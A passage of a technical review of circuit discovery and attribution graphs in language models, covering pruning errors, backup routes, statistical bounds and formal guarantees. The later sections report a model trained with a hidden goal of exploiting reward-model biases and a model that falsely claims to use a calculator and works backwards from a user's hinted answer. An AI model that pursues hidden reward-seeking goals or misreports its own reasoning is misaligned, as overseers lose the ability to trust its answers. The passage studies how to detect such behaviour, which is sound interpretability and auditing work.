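The gradient ranking approximates the ablation ranking, yet it produced better circuits. Ablating one of two features that do the same job may change nothing, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but a circuit that keeps neither fails. The gradient often gives both some credit, so some of what Zhang and Wang counted as errors in the gradient are improvements when choosing a set of features to keep.

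A difference in measurement explains another apparent conflict, between the results of Chen and colleagues and the 20-prompt experiment of Ameisen and colleagues, in which ablation effects tracked influence well. Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs in its range of layers fixed, so those layers can't compensate for the ablation. They then compared effects on a logarithmic scale, where tiny effects still count. Effects measured this way can track influence even when they are too small to matter for the answer.

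Measuring features in pairs recovers some of what single ablations miss. For features just below the cutoff, Chen and colleagues calculated

synergy(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g)

where M is how much of the model's performance a set of features restores. They paired each candidate with eight features that the ranking had already kept, and moved it up if the typical synergy was positive. With 50 features, this lowered the KL divergence on names from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2-2B. Plain gradient ranking needed 75 features to do as well. At 200 features, the advantage had disappeared.

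With 200 features, even the best of these circuits reproduced only 43 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name in Llama-3.2-1B and 55 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

### Attacking the parts that pruning removed

A common way to test a circuit is to keep a few parts of the model and delete the rest. This test can fail to detect that the circuit is missing a part if the deleted parts cancel each other. Suppose the right word leads a wrong one by 2 logits, part A adds 5 to the wrong word, and part B subtracts 5 from it. Deleting both doesn't change the lead, so a pruning method may label both unimportant. But deleting B alone makes the wrong word win by 3. A graph without A and B doesn't show that the answer depends on B.

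*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses adversarial sampling to find such cases. Each removed part gets a number between 0 and 1, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it fully in place and values in between weaken it. Testing every combination is impossible, so the method starts from some combination and uses gradient ascent to change the numbers in the direction that damages the answer most. If the answer survives the worst combination the search finds, the removed parts are probably unimportant. In the example, the search would set B to 0 and A to 1.

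They build their graphs from subcomponents of the model's weight matrices instead of transcoders. They divide the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into about 10,000 active subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. To build a graph for one prediction, they use optimization to search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still produces the predicted word. They compared graphs built with and without adversarial sampling.

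In "The princess lost her crown.", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph without adversarial sampling has 6 subcomponents, and the graph with it has 150. The table shows the probability of "her" under different treatments of the removed parts.

| Treatment of the removed parts | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Weakened at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
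| Worst combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The adversarial test shows that many of the parts removed from the six-subcomponent graph suppress rival predictions, so removing some but not others makes the model lose the answer. Deletion alone would suggest that the six subcomponents explain the prediction and the rest of the model only interferes with it. The small graph even does better than the full model, because it has lost the parts that support other words. Random weakening didn't expose the problem either. A graph that Bushnaq and colleagues pruned with random weakening had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

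In their other main example, the model closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >" with a probability of 0.547. The graph had 158 subcomponents with adversarial sampling and 14 without. When they removed the layer-1 attention outputs at the last position from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015, so these parts matter. They then removed the same parts from the 158-subcomponent graph. With everything outside the graph deleted, the probability stayed at about 1.000, which wrongly suggests that the parts are unnecessary. With adversarial sampling instead of deletion, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

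The small graphs are still informative about the main paths. The six subcomponents for "her" correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the two leading paths of the larger graph. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects from "lost" that a pronoun may follow. The six also produced "her" when the experimenters replaced "princess" with "lady". In the case studies of Ameisen and colleagues, strong paths also usually had the predicted effects. The tests give different answers about whether a small graph with strong paths is complete.

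Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem is likely to affect every method that finds a circuit by removing parts without an adversarial test. This is plausible, but they showed it only for their own decomposition of a small model. We can't infer from their ratio of 150 to 6 how many features are missing from a pruned transcoder graph. Graphs are usually pruned by influence, which is a different procedure and lacks even the weaker test that gave misleading results in their optimization.

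### One circuit, several scores

How well a circuit seems to explain a model can depend on how the experimenter removes everything else. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that existing faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method. The results for "her" are a later, extreme example, in which one graph scored 0.895 or almost zero depending on how the same removed parts were treated.

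The choice of metric also matters when the circuits and the ablation stay the same. On name sentences in Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues compared their gradient ranking with a version of RelP, the method that changes the rules of the backward pass. With 50 features, the KL divergences were nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.32, but the gradient ranking's circuits reproduced 27 per cent of the model's preference for the right name and RelP's only 15 per cent. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next words, while the other score compares only the right and wrong names, so a circuit can get better at choosing between the names without getting closer to the model's whole output.

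Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar spread for their decomposition as a whole. They measured its quality as the percentage of the original model's training needed to match the decomposition's accuracy on ordinary text. This was 82 per cent with all subcomponents in place, 27 per cent when they weakened the unimportant ones at random, and between 8 and 12 per cent when they deleted them. None of these figures is the true one, so a comparison between two methods is fair only if both treat the unimportant subcomponents the same way.

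Stricter tests don't solve the problem, because it isn't obvious how strict a test should be. The KL divergence between the decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A long enough search can exploit random interference between parts that play no real role on the prompt, so requiring complete robustness would rule out explanations that are good for almost every purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest starting from the ablations a researcher might realistically perform and the inputs that matter, and checking whether the explanation holds for those.

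## Which weak paths can decide an answer and still be pruned?

A pruned graph keeps the paths that contribute most to the answer's logit. But the token the model outputs depends on that logit's lead over the next highest one, and a path weak enough to be pruned can contribute more than that lead.

Suppose six features act directly on the logits of two candidate tokens, X and Y, with these invented contributions:

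| Feature | To X | To Y | To X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| E | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 10 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

X leads by 0.5. If no other token is in contention, X has a probability of 62 per cent.

In a graph traced back from X, A has 40 per cent of the influence, B 30, C 20, D 6, E 4 and F none. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the rule of Mazur and colleagues keeps A, B and C, while that of Ameisen and colleagues keeps only A and B. Both rules drop D, E and F. They still do so when the graph is traced back from both tokens, weighted by their probabilities, because A, B and C still have about 92 per cent of the influence.

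Yet deleting D lowers X to 9.4, just below Y, so a model that always outputs its top token changes its answer. Deleting A, the most influential feature, lowers both logits by 4 and leaves X's lead at 0.5. A, B and C together give each token a logit of 9, so even the larger pruned graph doesn't explain why the model chose X.

Ameisen and colleagues didn't report how often pruning removes a feature like D. In their systematic tests, they measured changes in the output probabilities and in other features, and a change in probabilities can be small even when the top token changes. In this example, deleting D lowers X's probability only from 62 to 47.5 per cent.

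### Tracing the difference between two logits

Researchers can avoid this loss by tracing back from X's lead over Y, called a contrastive target. The backward pass then starts from the vector that scores X minus the vector that scores Y. Each edge into the target is the feature's contribution to X minus its contribution to Y, as in the last column of the table. The edges from A, B and C are zero. The absolute values of the edges sum to 1.5, of which D has 40 per cent, F has 33 and E has 27, so D now ranks first.

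The logit difference that researchers use to measure performance on the name task is a contrast of this kind. Other tasks have many right answers, such as continuing "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17". *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) scores this task by taking the probability of years more than ten years after the start and subtracting the probability of years more than ten years before it. An attribution graph can't use this score directly, because probabilities are not linear in the logits, but it could use the average logit of the first group minus that of the second.

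A contrastive graph leaves out features that raise both candidates' logits equally. Suppose a third token Z has a logit of 5, none of it from these six features. Without A and B, X would fall to 3 and Y to 2.5, and Z would win. A and B are therefore necessary for the answer, but they have no edges in the graph of X minus Y. A full explanation also needs a graph of X alone.

The choice of rival also changes the explanation. When the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues names Michael Jordan's sport, one path promotes sports in general, and another runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. The general path should mostly cancel out if the rival is "football", but matter a great deal if the rival is a word like "the". When a model spreads its probability over hundreds of words, there is no obvious rival to choose.

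Contrastive targets also correct only the last step of the graph. Suppose D switches on when its input exceeds 1.55, and its inputs are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 1.6, so D is on. Removing the input of 0.1 turns D off and makes Y the answer. That input has only about 6 per cent of the influence on D, so pruning may well delete it whichever target the researcher chose.

Frozen normalization does less harm to these graphs. The final normalization divides every logit by the same number, so a wrong denominator changes the gaps between logits but not which token has the highest logit.

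### Features that are switched off

The standard graph leaves out inactive features, whose outgoing edges would all be zero. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this assumes only active features take part in producing an answer. They found an exception in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature gets +3 from the form of the question and −5 from a "known name" feature, and its threshold is 1. Its pre-activation is −2, so it stays off and the model answers. Without the "known name" feature, the pre-activation would be 3, and the model might decline. The suppression can therefore be necessary for the answer, but the graph doesn't show it because the "can't answer" feature is inactive. Raising the pruning threshold to 100 per cent doesn't bring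 the feature back, because it was missing before pruning. The same gap matters when a model makes up facts about an unfamiliar person, since explaining the mistake requires finding what kept the "can't answer" features off.

Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and looking at every feature active on at least one prompt of a pair. A researcher can then add such a feature to the graph for Michael Jordan and trace what suppressed it. The comparison works only if someone already suspects that familiarity matters, and it can't find a feature that is inactive on both prompts.

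They suggest deleting active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones switch on, which wouldn't require a guess. With about 235 active features per token in Haiku, a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 runs. The search would also miss features with more than one suppressor. If a "famous athlete" feature added another −4 in the example, the pre-activation would be −6, and deleting either suppressor alone would leave the "can't answer" feature off.

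Studying many prompts at once doesn't solve the problem either. The decoder and encoder vectors of any two features give a weight V that is the same on every prompt, but many large weights join features that never fire together. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues weight V by how often the features are active together:

V × E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over a large set of text. If the source always switches the target off, the product a_s · a_t is always zero, and so is the score. The filter therefore removes completely inhibitory connections along with accidental ones.

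Some inhibition appears in the graphs. On the Michael Jordan prompt, basketball features have negative edges to the logit for "football", which are visible because that logit is a node in the graph. Inhibition can also act on the answer. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, which can narrow its lead.

### Backup routes

If either of two paths is enough to produce an answer, deleting only one of them doesn't change the answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways a component can depend on its inputs as logic gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

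Reportedly, gradient methods that start from the clean run find none of the edges in an OR gate, and those that start from the contrast run find none in an AND gate. To see why in a simple model, let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs, each equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run.

| Gate | Output | Slope for x₁ in the clean run | Slope for x₁ in the contrast run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 |
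| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Methods that delete edges one at a time do slightly better, because they keep one of an OR gate's two inputs. Deleting the first input tested has no effect, so the method discards it. Deleting the second then turns the gate off, so the method keeps it. The order of testing determines which input stays in the circuit.

A circuit with only one of the routes can reproduce the answer, so testing the circuit alone won't reveal that a route is missing. Chen, Yang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the circuit from the full model and measuring how much performance dropped. If a second route remains outside the circuit, the model still performs well.

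One experiment ran three existing methods on GPT-2 small in two ways, first with the usual patching of contrast activations into the clean run, and then with patching in both directions at once. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement, and the circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges. Circuits from the two versions reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, but removing a circuit found in both directions damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found in the usual way. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, the plain gradient method. The usual circuits had therefore left out routes that the model could still use after those circuits were removed.

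The evidence that the missing routes are OR gates is less direct. Chen, Yang and colleagues classified an edge as OR if only patching in the clean direction found it, as AND if only the usual direction did, and as ADDER if both did. They then deleted one or two edges at each receiving component. Deleting one OR edge had little effect, but this is almost guaranteed, because an edge is put in that group when deleting it has little effect. The classification also depends on giving both directions the same number of edges, since otherwise ADDER edges can end up in the wrong group.

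Comparing the gates with the known name circuit provides more independent evidence. The edges into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while the edges into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions.

Real backups are rarely exact OR gates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text by replacing each head's output with its output on other text. The rest of the model's compensation is the difference between the head's lost direct effect and the actual change in the logit. Averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, compensation appeared for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete, and the logit still changed noticeably.

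This incompleteness helps explain why backup heads get some gradient attribution on real prompts, although the slope in an exact OR gate is zero. McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

A backup route can disappear from an attribution graph in two ways. It may do nothing until the main route fails, as the backup heads in the name circuit mostly do, so it has little or no influence on the unmodified prompt. Alternatively, both routes may be active and split the influence between them. A single feature with 12 per cent of the influence would rank near the top of most graphs, but six features with the same effect and 2 per cent each could all fall below the cutoff. Merging similar features into supernodes doesn't prevent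 this, because researchers group them after pruning.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, reports a similar loss in a circuit of attention heads. The method alternates between cutting the weakest edges and retraining the model slightly to work with the rest. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this left 24 heads, including all three main Name Movers but only five of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Senthil Kumar suggests that rankings computed on an intact model may give backups little weight.

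### Many small contributions

Suppose pruning removes 400 features, each of which changes the lead by 0.01 logits. If the changes all have the same sign, they add up to 4 logits. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √400 × 0.01 = 0.2 logits. Influence is the same in both cases because it uses absolute values. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by adding up the signed contributions before deleting the features.

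Removing components one at a time can make a group look unimportant even when its joint effect is large. Senthil Kumar deleted edges one at a time from circuits found in unmodified models. The circuits performed the task, but in the median circuit no single deletion lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points or more.

More edges mattered individually in the retrained models' circuits, but the median share was still only 2.5 to 15 per cent, depending on the task. Deleting a whole circuit did far more damage. On name sentences, it lowered median accuracy from 99 to 52 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. Deleting the same number of random edges left median accuracy at 98 per cent.

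Small additive effects and backup routes can both produce results like these. Senthil Kumar tested for interactions with 169,476 deletions of edge pairs over 48 runs. Every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects, so the effects are not simply additive. However, these experiments used the retrained models, and edges may interact differently in the originals.

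### How much of the model does an answer need?

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured how much of a model's output survives when most of its edges are deleted. They used ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words each. In their graphs, every head has a separate edge for each pair of tokens, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges on a 100-token input. For each passage they did the following:

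1. They scored each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything that arrives at the same node.
2. Starting from the final state of the last token, they added the highest-scoring available edge, again and again, until they reached a set number of edges.
3. They set all other edges to zero and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones.

They call the resulting subgraph a trace. The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

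| Share of edges kept | What the trace recovers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Little; the error is high |
| About 0.1% | The most likely token |
| About 1% | The top 40 to 60% of the probability mass |
| About ten times as many again | More than 60% of the probability mass |

For the graph with 5 million edges, a trace of 0.1 per cent keeps about 5,000 edges and a trace of 1 per cent keeps about 50,000. At 0.1 per cent, about four fifths of the edges are in the early and early-middle layers. Later layers and attention heads make up a growing share of larger traces. Once a trace recovers the top tenth of the probability mass, each further equal gain in mass requires multiplying the number of edges by a roughly constant factor. Kervadec and colleagues interpret this as many fairly independent paths adding up, but they infer it from the shape of the curve and didn't separate the paths.

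All ten models tended to use more edges when they were less certain of the prediction, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22 and ranging from 0.04 to 0.37. They also tended to use fewer edges when the predicted word was common, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. A model can be uncertain because several tokens have similar probabilities, and a weak path is most likely to decide the answer on such prompts. Small graphs may therefore be least complete on these prompts, though the weak correlation with uncertainty makes this only a tendency.

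The method scores an edge by the size of its vector, so it can prune a small vector that decides the output and keep a large one that has no effect. A better score might therefore find smaller traces that work equally well, and Kervadec and colleagues treat their trace sizes as upper bounds. Setting edges to zero can also produce activations that the model never normally has. When the team deleted only the non-residual edges in the trace, predictions broke down once the trace contained more than about 0.01 per cent of the graph. This shows that the selected edges matter, but not that the unselected ones are unimportant.

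These percentages of edges don't translate into influence thresholds for attribution graphs. Kervadec and colleagues counted edges between whole heads and MLP layers, while attribution graphs contain only the active features of a transcoder.

### Features for rare inputs

A graph of an ordinary prompt can't show a feature that is active only on unusual ones. This problem resembles the one with the "can't answer" features but is harder to solve, because comparing prompts reveals a feature only if one of them activates it, and researchers may not know which prompts do.

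Even a common behaviour can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The features also became more specialized as the transcoder grew. A graph of one prompt therefore shows only some of the features that can lead the model to say "during".

The transcoder may also have no feature for a rare input. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model was trained on about 3 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about three times in training, which is probably too few to learn a feature for it. The model's response to that concept would then go into error nodes. The graph for the scrambled request for password-stealing code has many error nodes, which is consistent with this. But that is one prompt, and it shows that the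 transcoder failed on an unusual input, not that the model has a special mechanism for it.

Even a large sample of text can miss rare connections. Ameisen and colleagues used about 150 million tokens to check which features ever fire together, and they acknowledge that they may have missed the tokens where some connections matter. A feature that fires on one token in a billion has about an 86 per cent chance of never appearing in a sample of that size.

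### When is it safe to ignore the weak paths?

Much of the evidence supports the view that these losses rarely matter because most of the influence is in a few nodes. Pruning removes most of the nodes but reduces completeness only modestly. In ablation experiments by Ameisen and colleagues, few connections had both low influence and a large effect. Kervadec and colleagues could recover the most likely token using one edge in a thousand.

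Haider and colleagues trained masks that could switch off anything from a whole layer to a single neuron. They found that many neurons inside supposedly important components were unnecessary. How much they could remove depended on the task. Choosing a later year needed only a few MLP layers, while the name task needed all of them.

Senthil Kumar's circuits show that a model can learn to do a task with a few edges, but not that the original model did. Some had only three edges, and they were smaller than the best circuits from unmodified models in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model. However, the same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32.

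The accuracy test also allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, so pruning could remove a path that decides one prompt in 25 and still pass. The final circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 per cent of test prompts, which is good agreement for describing a task but does not guarantee the same answer on any particular prompt.

For a single prompt, a researcher can check whether pruning could have changed the answer by adding up the contributions of the pruned features that raised X relative to Y. If the sum is smaller than X's lead over Y, deleting any or all of these contributions can't change the answer in the linear graph. In the first example, D and E add up to 1.0 and the lead is 0.5, so the pruned features could decide the answer. If A gave Y 1.5 instead of 4, the lead would be 3, and losing D and E wouldn't change the answer.

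This check needs only the edges into the two logits, which the full graph already contains. It tests direct contributions with attention fixed, so it doesn't account for a weak input that keeps a strong feature above its threshold, or a later layer that responds when a feature disappears. It also doesn't account for features that are off. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, for example, the "can't answer" features would add zero to the sum, although switching them on could stop the model from answering.

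## Can a pruned graph show that a mechanism is absent?

Adding up the pruned contributions can show that they didn't determine one answer in the linear graph. A claim that a mechanism is absent is much broader, because it means that nothing of a certain kind influenced the answer, whether through a pruned feature, an error node or a change in attention.

Two experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku show why claims that a mechanism is absent are harder to test than claims that one is present. Researchers at Anthropic gave the model problems that involved cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. In one prompt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, and it gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The graph had paths to 0.8 from features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5. When the researchers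 suppressed these features, the model moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the suggested answer, its reasoning ended at the new one. Both results support the claim that the model worked backwards from the hint.

On a prompt without a hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it doesn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation and suggested that the model was guessing. The researchers said they couldn't rule out calculations missing from the graph. The model might favour certain digits, for example, because the cosine of a random angle is often close to 1 or −1. They had no path to suppress, so they couldn't test this the way they had tested the hint.

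### A hidden goal that the researchers already knew

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that had not been told the goal then investigated the model. The goal was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also exploited the other 5. The three teams with access to the training data found the goal.

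Another group at Anthropic then studied the same model with attribution graphs, knowing what the goal was. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on chats. One feature was active almost only on the documents about reward-model biases, yet it was also active in each of 100 short chats on other subjects. When the researchers gave the model the same questions without the chat format, the feature was active once.

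The graphs linked this feature and several related ones to biased answers, and suppressing these features made the answers much rarer.

| Request | Biased addition to the answer | Normally | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | A verse about the poem itself | 48% | 12% |
| Name the top law schools | Advice to call 9-1-1 after a crime | 42% | 6% |
| Name the top law schools | Advice to vote | 56% | 0% |

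The model also named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. In the graph for that answer, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak. The paths from features for herbs and other ingredients were stronger, probably because the researchers had trained the chocolate bias directly. But pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". If pruning had removed the weak path, the graph would have shown only a habit of recommending chocolate, not the hidden goal.

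These experiments are good evidence that the hidden goal influenced the answers, but they don't show how often the method would miss such a goal. The researchers knew what to look for and chose prompts on which the model acted on its goal. They had also trained the transcoder on the documents that taught the model about the biases, which made a matching feature much more likely. A goal that a model acquired by accident might have no matching feature, and its effects would then go into error nodes.

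To measure the miss rate, researchers would need many models, some with hidden goals and some without, and investigators who didn't know which were which. If a method misses a share q of hidden goals, it finds all of n goals with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At the usual 5 per cent level, one success is compatible with any miss rate up to 95 per cent. Thirty successes in 30 models would lower that limit to about 10 per cent. Researchers at Anthropic who replicated the hidden-goal model found a related feature, but they ran no blinded exercise and were unsure whether the feature would have helped to discover the goal.

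The more often a method misses mechanisms, the weaker the evidence of absence when it finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal and the search never raises a false alarm. If the method misses 10 per cent of goals, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If it misses 90 per cent, the probability falls only to 9.1 per cent. The group that made the graphs thought that if their current methods found no problems, this would be very modest evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed one.

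### Testing the components that nobody patched

Kramár and colleagues developed a statistical test that limits how large an effect AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, could have missed. It patches many components in each run:

1. Rank all components with AtP* and set aside the top K, which researchers can patch one by one.
2. Choose a random subset of the others, giving each component the same probability p of being in it.
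3. Overwrite the whole subset with contrast values in a single run, and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat this m times with new random subsets.
5. For each component, take the average change in the runs that included it and subtract the average change in the runs that didn't. The difference d estimates the component's own effect.
6. Use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, to find the smallest size θ for which the data rule out an effect of θ or more in every component.

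The test statistic for a component is

t = (θ − |d|) / s

where s is the standard error of d. Suppose 200 of 2,000 runs include a certain neuron, the metric's changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, and d is 0.02. The standard error is 0.5 × √(1/200 + 1/1800) = 0.037. For 99 per cent confidence, t must be about 2.3, so the data rule out effects above 0.02 + 2.3 × 0.037, or about 0.11.

The bound for the whole set is the largest bound for any of its components, so it grows with the number of components. Among the 2.7 billion neuron nodes that Kramár and colleagues counted for Chinchilla 70B, chance alone would produce some differences of about six standard errors. With the numbers above, the bound would be about 0.3 even if no neuron had any effect. Four times as many runs would halve the bound.

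Kramár and colleagues tried the test after setting aside the top 1,024 components. In a case with one large false negative, the bound showed its size fairly early. In another, with many prompt pairs and no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs, and the test took far fewer runs than patching 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

The test relies on the effect of patching a subset being roughly the sum of the separate effects, which isn't true when there are backup components. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to support the answer. Patching one then does nothing, but patching both lowers the metric by 3. If p is 0.1, a subset that contains one neuron also contains the other 10% of the time, so the test estimates an effect of −0.3 for each. This is larger in magnitude than the true individual effect of zero, but far smaller than the joint effect.

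The t-test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found this was usually true, but they suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the data instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable.

The bound applies only to single components, too, so it doesn't limit the combined effect of many small ones.

Still, the test has an important advantage over a frozen graph, because it runs the original model and lets attention patterns change. Researchers could apply it to the transcoder features that pruning removes, but the result would not cover error nodes or features that are inactive on both prompts.

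### What formal guarantees cover

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including untested ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full model's output. They connected a copy of the circuit to the same input as the full network, and had the software search the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than that distance. The guarantee holds if the software proves that no such input exists.

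They compared this with a method that tests each circuit only on sample inputs. The table shows the share of circuits that matched the model throughout a small region around the inputs, and how long the search took.

| Images | Sampling: matched | Sampling: time | Proof: matched | Proof: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 100% | 612 s |
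| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (airport taxiways) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

The circuits found by proof were only slightly larger. A second guarantee covers the values that the removed parts can take, since a circuit that works when they are set to zero may fail when they take other values. The networks were image classifiers that researchers commonly use to test verification software, and the circuits had fewer than about 70 neurons or filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for the most advanced models.

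Parts of a model outside a circuit may affect the model's output even if the circuit matches the model perfectly. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to illustrate different kinds of minimal circuit. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of its six parts are 1.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
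| v₆ | 0 |

The output always equals x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. If the other parts are zero, v₁ alone gives the right output, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. A researcher could prove that the circuit of v₂ and v₄ matches the network on every input and needs both parts. But the network also uses v₁, since changing only v₁ in the full network always changes the output.

Replacing the removed parts with their values on another input doesn't reveal the mistake either. If v₁, v₃, v₅ and v₆ all take their values from the same input, the number of 1s among them is always even, and the output stays right. It can change only if they take values from different inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful if the test allows such mixtures and its replacement inputs include all the inputs for which the circuit must work. Under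 these conditions, removing parts one at a time leads to a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, that a circuit won't change if someone edits the set of examples used to find it. They delete each example with probability p, run a circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, they certify it as in. If it is missing from more than τ of them, they certify it as out. They make no decision about the others, which they leave out of the final circuit. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

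r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Raising p to 0.99 gives an r of 59, but each run then uses only about one example in a hundred.

The largest language model Anani and colleagues tested was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, though they expect the method to work on larger ones. On three tasks, the certified circuits did as well as ordinary EAP-IG circuits on prompts like those used for discovery, with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges.

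If a discovery method misses a component on every subset of the examples, the component is certified as outside the circuit, however much the model relies on it. Components that matter only for some examples can also be left out, because the method finds them in some runs and not in others. In a circuit for recognizing digital watches, many of the neurons left out for this reason responded to hands and wrists. Leaving them out raised the circuit's accuracy by 26 per cent, but this doesn't show that the full model ignores hands and wrists.

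Sometimes the certified circuits did far better than the full model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs hard for image classifiers, the full ResNet-101 model classified 7 per cent correctly and its certified circuits 94 per cent. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would have scored 100 per cent. The high score therefore doesn't explain why the full model gets most of these images wrong. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour.

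### When a program reads the graph

Some researchers now use programs to label and group the features in a graph. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, developed the probe-prompting method mentioned earlier. Their program works on a graph after pruning:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt, and in the answer if it is available, and writes four or five short test prompts about them.
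2. The program records where each feature is active on these test prompts.
3. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles: it detects a particular word, detects a family of related words, represents a relation, or promotes a word.
4. The program merges features with the same role and name into supernodes.

Gemma-2-2B completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". After pruning, 1,182 features remained for this prompt. The program put 458 of them into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-labelled graph with 21 features had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

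Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to make the model answer with another state's capital. They suppressed the groups for the original city, state or capital and strengthened those for the new one, while letting attention respond. For each pair of states, they tried several combinations of groups and strengths and kept the best result. This worked for 72.8 per cent of the 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features and 4.2 per cent for features chosen so that their total influence matched that of the groups. In three other subject areas, the success rate was between 19 and 78 per cent.

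These results are good evidence that the labelled groups affect the answer, but the program has no access to the features that pruning removed. The eight groups also leave out 724 of the features that remained after pruning. Although the diagram looks complete, a replacement score of 0.53 means that 47 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes at least partly outside these groups.

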